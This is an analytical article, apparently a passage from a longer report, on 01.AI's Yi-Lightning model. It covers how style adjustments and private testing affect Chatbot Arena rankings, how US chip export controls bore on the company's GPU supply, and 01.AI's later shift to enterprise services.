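DPO is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which the Arena also uses to calculate its scores. In this model, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between two numbers. 01.AI was therefore training for nearly what the Arena measures. That is a sensible way to make a useful assistant, but it also rewards anything else raters like, including length and attractive formatting.

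### How much style contributed

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced "style control". This method adds variables to the Arena's Bradley-Terry calculation for the differences between the two answers in length and in number of headers, lists and bold passages. The calculation can then attribute part of a win to style instead of to the model. Length had the largest effect, about eight times that of lists, which came second.

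The adjustment changed the order of the models closest to Yi-Lightning. Grok-2 fell from second to fifth, GPT-4o's May version rose from fifth to second, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth. Yi-Lightning had not been released at that point, but the June 2025 rankings in Cherry AI show a similar pattern. Yi-Lightning was 42nd without style control and 48th with it. Judging by the developers and training dates in the list, GPT-4o's May version went from 43rd to 35th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 43rd to 25th. Lee had told TMTPost that Yi-Lightning surpassed both models, but it was about level with them in the unadjusted scores and behind them after the adjustment.

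According to Pandaily's *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’*, the earlier Yi-Large ranked first by plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of English answers, but second to GPT-4 Turbo once the test corrected for answer length.

Style control may correct too much. LMSYS notes that explaining the reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better, so the adjustment can penalize a model for giving better answers. Scores in that part of the June 2025 list were also so close that a few points could move a model several places. But both caveats also apply to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained 18 places while Yi-Lightning lost six. Most likely, Yi-Lightning was a real improvement on Yi-Large, and its style explains why it scored level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

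### Private testing and access to prompts

Singh and colleagues raise a different objection. They found that the Arena let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between those scores. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

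The study also found that the Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others, which gave those companies more user prompts to learn from. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. Cohere had an interest in the outcome because it competes on the Arena, and the study discloses this.

None of these findings is about 01.AI. The search for private models ran from January to March 2025, after Yi-Lightning's release, and identified none from the company. Yi-Lightning already had its score on the day it came out, so visitors must have been voting on it earlier, but 01.AI has not said how many versions it entered. Even one extra version could have mattered, because two identical entries scored 17 points apart, more than eight times Yi-Lightning's lead over GPT-4o. 01.AI ran its own closed models, so it could also have collected the prompts that Arena visitors sent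 to Yi-Large from May onward, but there is no evidence that it trained on them.

### After October 2024

By June 2025, eight months after its debut, newer models had pushed Yi-Lightning down to 42nd place. Its score had risen to 1302 and GPT-4o's to 1300, so the whole scale had shifted and the gap between them was still two points. The leading model had a score of 1480, which implies that it would win about 74% of its votes against Yi-Lightning.

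## What the episode shows about US chip controls

01.AI trained Yi-Lightning while the United States was restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. If a Chinese startup could match GPT-4o using 2,000 GPUs, the restrictions may have failed, or they may never have been able to stop a project of that size. Which explanation is right depends partly on what the rules covered and how 01.AI got its chips.

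### The rules of 2022 and 2023

Nvidia said the US government told it on 26 August 2022 that it needed a license to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*). In October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs export controls, issued a broader rule on advanced chips and computers containing them.

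Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it was fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore keep selling to China by slowing the data exchange, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to the rules. One resulting chip, the H800, does the arithmetic of training as fast as an H100, but its links to other GPUs run at less than half the speed.

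Slow links between GPUs particularly slow the training of a mixture-of-experts model, because the GPUs send tokens to one another at every expert layer. 01.AI's extra penalties for uneven traffic would have helped more on H800s than on H100s. But communication slows training on any large cluster, so these penalties don't prove that the chip rules shaped Yi-Lightning's design.

On 17 October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange test. A chip now needed a license if its computing performance alone was high enough. A second test covered weaker chips with high performance for their area. The main measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number, and the threshold is 4,800. The H100 and the H800 both perform 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, so each scores about 15,800. Export Compliance Daily reported that US officials had confirmed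 the new rule would cover the H800.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the update also required a license to sell these chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data center was. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud providers, a gap CSET pointed out at the time. They could also keep using the chips they already had.

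### Where 01.AI's chips came from

Lee founded 01.AI in May 2023, so the company had about five months to buy H800s legally, and it bought them in that time. Bloomberg's *AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee builds US$1 bil startup in eight months* reports that the company borrowed from Sinovation Ventures, Lee's investment firm, to buy chips. "We basically bet the farm and overspent our original bank account," Lee said.

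In November 2023 Lee said that 01.AI had enough Nvidia chips for 18 months, while Silicon UK gave the range as 12 to 18 months. In *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban*, Shilov objected that the figure means little unless we know how large the planned models were and how many GPUs they needed. If the 18-month figure is right, the supply would have lasted until May 2025, so 01.AI probably trained Yi-Lightning on chips that reached China before the 2023 rule.

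DigiTimes reported in January 2024 that 01.AI was also exploring Chinese chips, which would have meant rewriting its software. Yi-Lightning still depended on Nvidia. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* describes a large GPU cluster called XCloud and code written specifically for Nvidia's Hopper generation, but does not explain how 01.AI obtained the chips.

Lee's statements leave it unclear whether 01.AI owned the chips it reportedly bought. In the same week that Bloomberg reported the purchases, TMTPost's *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI Unveils Open Source Model* (2023) quoted him as saying that the company had leased computing power from Chinese cloud providers. By January 2025 he was saying that 01.AI owned no GPUs. Perhaps the company had paid for chips that its cloud partners owned, or had transferred its own chips to them, but neither Lee nor Alibaba has explained.

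The H100s are harder to explain, because Nvidia had needed a license to export the chip to China since before it went on sale. Lee told Rai in May 2024 that 01.AI had trained its models on H100s "legally brought into China", and Rai reported that Alibaba had supplied some of them. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei concludes that if DeepSeek has any H100s, they must have been smuggled.

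Lee may have been using "H100" for the whole Hopper generation. Amodei had done the same when he told interviewers that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 H100s, which he corrected in the essay to a mixture of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20. But Rai lists 01.AI's H800s separately, which makes a mix-up less likely. There is no public evidence that 01.AI broke the rules or that it obtained the H100s legally.

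### Scarcity and good engineering

Lee argued that having few chips made his engineers better. "Necessity is the mother of invention," he told Rai, adding that 01.AI got as much as it could out of its computing power. He likened the biggest models to a spaceship, magnificent but no help in getting from Sacramento to San Francisco. He thought most customers needed a competitive model at a fraction of the price. In November 2023, he said that a very good infrastructure team might get 2,000 GPUs' worth of work out of 1,000, according to Silicon UK.

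When TMTPost asked Kai-Fu Lee at Yi-Lightning's launch how China could further narrow the gap with the United States, he said it would be very difficult because others were training on 100,000 GPUs. He thought staying about six months behind was already a good result, and that doing better might take an unprecedented algorithm. In the same conversation, he said neither funding nor chips would prevent China's six leading startups from pre-training models. These statements are consistent if a few thousand GPUs are enough to follow the leaders but too few to overtake them.

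Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) goes further than Lee did, arguing that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. It argues that American engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers can't simply add more hardware and have to find better methods. The commentary expects China to make its own advanced chips eventually, at which point it will have both the chips and the methods. It also points to smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, and recommends that the United States invest at home instead of trying to hold back its rivals.

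The commentary is mainly about DeepSeek, and its conclusion depends on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. But it also says that other Chinese companies are probably developing efficient methods under the same pressure, a description that fits 01.AI.

Yi-Lightning gives this argument mixed support. The idea of splitting experts into smaller ones came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under the controls. But the basic method for balancing experts came from Google, and the sliding attention window, which saves so much memory, reached 01.AI through the French company Mistral. Neither Google nor Mistral faced American limits on buying chips. Efficient models are cheaper to run everywhere, which is a strong reason to develop them even without the controls.

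Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, 01.AI could not sensibly have spent enough to match the largest American training runs. At the $1.39 per GPU-hour that Lee's figures imply, training on 100,000 GPUs for 45 days would have cost $150 million, more than half of the $250 million funding round that TMTPost reports. The rental price was also low, which is odd if chips were desperately short, unless Alibaba gave a discount.

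### Efficiency and the size of the lead

Amodei's essay is the best-known reply to the critics. He has an obvious interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but his argument can be judged separately. He first observes that larger training runs produce better models. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that doubled training efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and the 60% model to $50 million.

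Amodei argues that when training becomes more efficient, a company will spend the same money or more on a better model, because a more capable model is worth so much. Efficient methods also spread, so American companies will soon use whatever DeepSeek has discovered. If everyone becomes twice as efficient, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times as much effective computing power. On this view, efficiency makes the controls more important, because each chip can do more.

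Amodei also argues that cheap Chinese models are less unusual than claimed. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. By that estimate, DeepSeek-V3 cost roughly what one would expect. He points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a "few $10M's" to train, far less than the billions that some comparisons assumed, and that Anthropic did not use a larger model to help train it.

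The same test can be applied to Yi-Lightning. Lee's figures put its cost at about a thirtieth of GPT-4's. 01.AI trained it roughly two years after OpenAI trained GPT-4, and at Amodei's rate costs would have fallen sixteenfold in that time. Yi-Lightning therefore cost about half what the trend predicts, a small difference given how rough all these numbers are. But it was also a better model than GPT-4, so it beat the trend by more than that.

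The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost roughly ten times as much to train as Yi-Lightning, is more favorable to 01.AI. Anthropic trained Sonnet in early 2024, and half a year of progress at Amodei's rate would only halve the cost. Some of the remaining fivefold difference reflects quality, since Sonnet was clearly ahead once the Arena's organizers adjusted for style, and some may reflect greater efficiency at 01.AI. The public figures are too vague to determine how much each factor contributed.

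In the dispute over export controls, the number of chips matters more than the cost. Amodei writes that the controls could never have kept a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He argues that a billion dollars' worth of chips can be hidden, but not a hundred billion dollars' worth. He expected the decisive models of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips. Yi-Lightning used 2,000 GPUs, which is 0.2% of one million and 4% of what DeepSeek reportedly had. A model trained on so few chips can't show whether the controls work at the scale where their supporters expect them to.

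Amodei's argument also has a weak point. A lead in chips matters only to the extent that it produces better models. If a follower can reproduce last year's best model for a few million dollars, and that model is good enough for most customers, the leader's large technical advantage gives it only a small commercial one. Lee had built his business plan on that possibility.

### What became of 01.AI

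At the October 2024 launch, Lee told TMTPost that 01.AI would "never abandon pre-training", but in mid-December the company told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them. According to KrASIA, Alibaba's model division, Tongyi, made offers to the pre-training staff, and Alibaba Cloud took in the infrastructure team. 01.AI and Alibaba also set up a joint laboratory, led by Alibaba, to work on very large models. *Kai-Fu Lee's internal speech* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, confirms that most of both teams moved.

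Rumors spread in early January that 01.AI had sold the teams and its GPUs to Alibaba. Lee denied both. He told KrASIA that only technology giants could afford to train super-large models, and that for a startup, spending on more GPUs "isn't the way forward for survival". He said he still believed larger models would be better. 01.AI would keep training models, but none larger than Yi-Lightning. This kept his promise in a narrow sense, but most of the people who had made it credible were gone.

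Lee was blunter in a later interview, Huxiu's *No longer chasing OpenAI* (2026), from June 2026, where he called base models a war of resources that was bound to end with a few companies left. He described leaving that war as a business decision, based on how much money it would take to come first and how likely that was.

He did not blame the chip controls. They may have played some part, since the stockpile would have been running down by then, and in the January interview he mentioned "global tech restrictions" as a reason for China to keep building large models. But other Chinese startups kept investing in pre-training under the same rules, and Huxiu names Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun among them. Zhipu and MiniMax each reached a market value of more than 100 billion yuan after going public. 01.AI had raised less outside money than most of its rivals, which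 explains its exit better than a rule that applied to all of them.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models cannot have caused 01.AI's original decision, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, writes that Lee conceded the model race after DeepSeek. 01.AI told its teams about the move before V3 came out in late December 2024, and R1, the model that caused a worldwide stir, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek's earlier models may have contributed, since DeepSeek-V2.5 was already about as good as Yi-Lightning and free to download.

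DeepSeek removed the reason to go back. 01.AI now adapts open-weight models for business customers, including DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). In September 2026 it closed the public platform where developers could try its models and pay to use them.

01.AI is doing better now than when it had a leading model. Huxiu reports audited revenue of 250 million yuan (about $35 million) for 2025 and orders of more than 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026. At the low point after the restructuring, a third of the company's desks were empty. Lee now compares 01.AI to Palantir, the American data-software company, and plans to list it on the stock market in 2027. In October 2026, state-backed investors in Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan, and 01.AI agreed to base its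 headquarters there.

01.AI could afford another training run like Yi-Lightning's, which at Lee's figure of $3 million to $4 million would cost about a tenth of its 2025 revenue. But the new model would have to compete with better ones that anyone can download for free, and the company would need to rebuild its team and repeat the research that Lee's figure excludes. Low training costs helped both 01.AI and its competitors catch up.

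### The chip gap in 2026

The companies that kept competing are better evidence about the controls themselves. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models, in October 2026, when the best closed American models were still some months ahead. After four years of restrictions, the gap was about as wide as the one Lee had called a good result in 2024.

Chip shortages have been easier to see in serving models than in training them. Fortune (2024) reported in June that Chinese AI companies were rationing their services because they lacked chips. Alibaba had already blamed the controls when it dropped plans to spin off its cloud business. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. American developers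 also run short of capacity, so the controls may not be the only cause. But a model that is cheap to run, as Yi-Lightning was, is worth more to a company that can't buy more GPUs.

The difference in hardware between China and the United States is large. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site. Amodei had expected the controls to leave DeepSeek further behind American companies in chips with the next generation of clusters, and he doubted that China could make enough of its own chips to meet demand. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

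Those rented chips complicate the critics' case. If Chinese developers trained strong models partly on Nvidia hardware in other countries, their success came partly from the gap that CSET described in 2023, and less from working with few chips. American policy also wavered. The Trump administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which Amodei had wanted to ban, and some members of Congress objected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. So nobody has seen what Chinese companies could do under controls as tight as supporters want.

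The US rule of 19 November 2026 comes closer to that test because it extends the license requirements to overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. The Business Times reported in the same month that Moonshot expected to release models more slowly if it lost those data centers. If Moonshot loses them and still keeps its present pace, critics of the controls will have far stronger evidence than a model trained on 2,000 GPUs.
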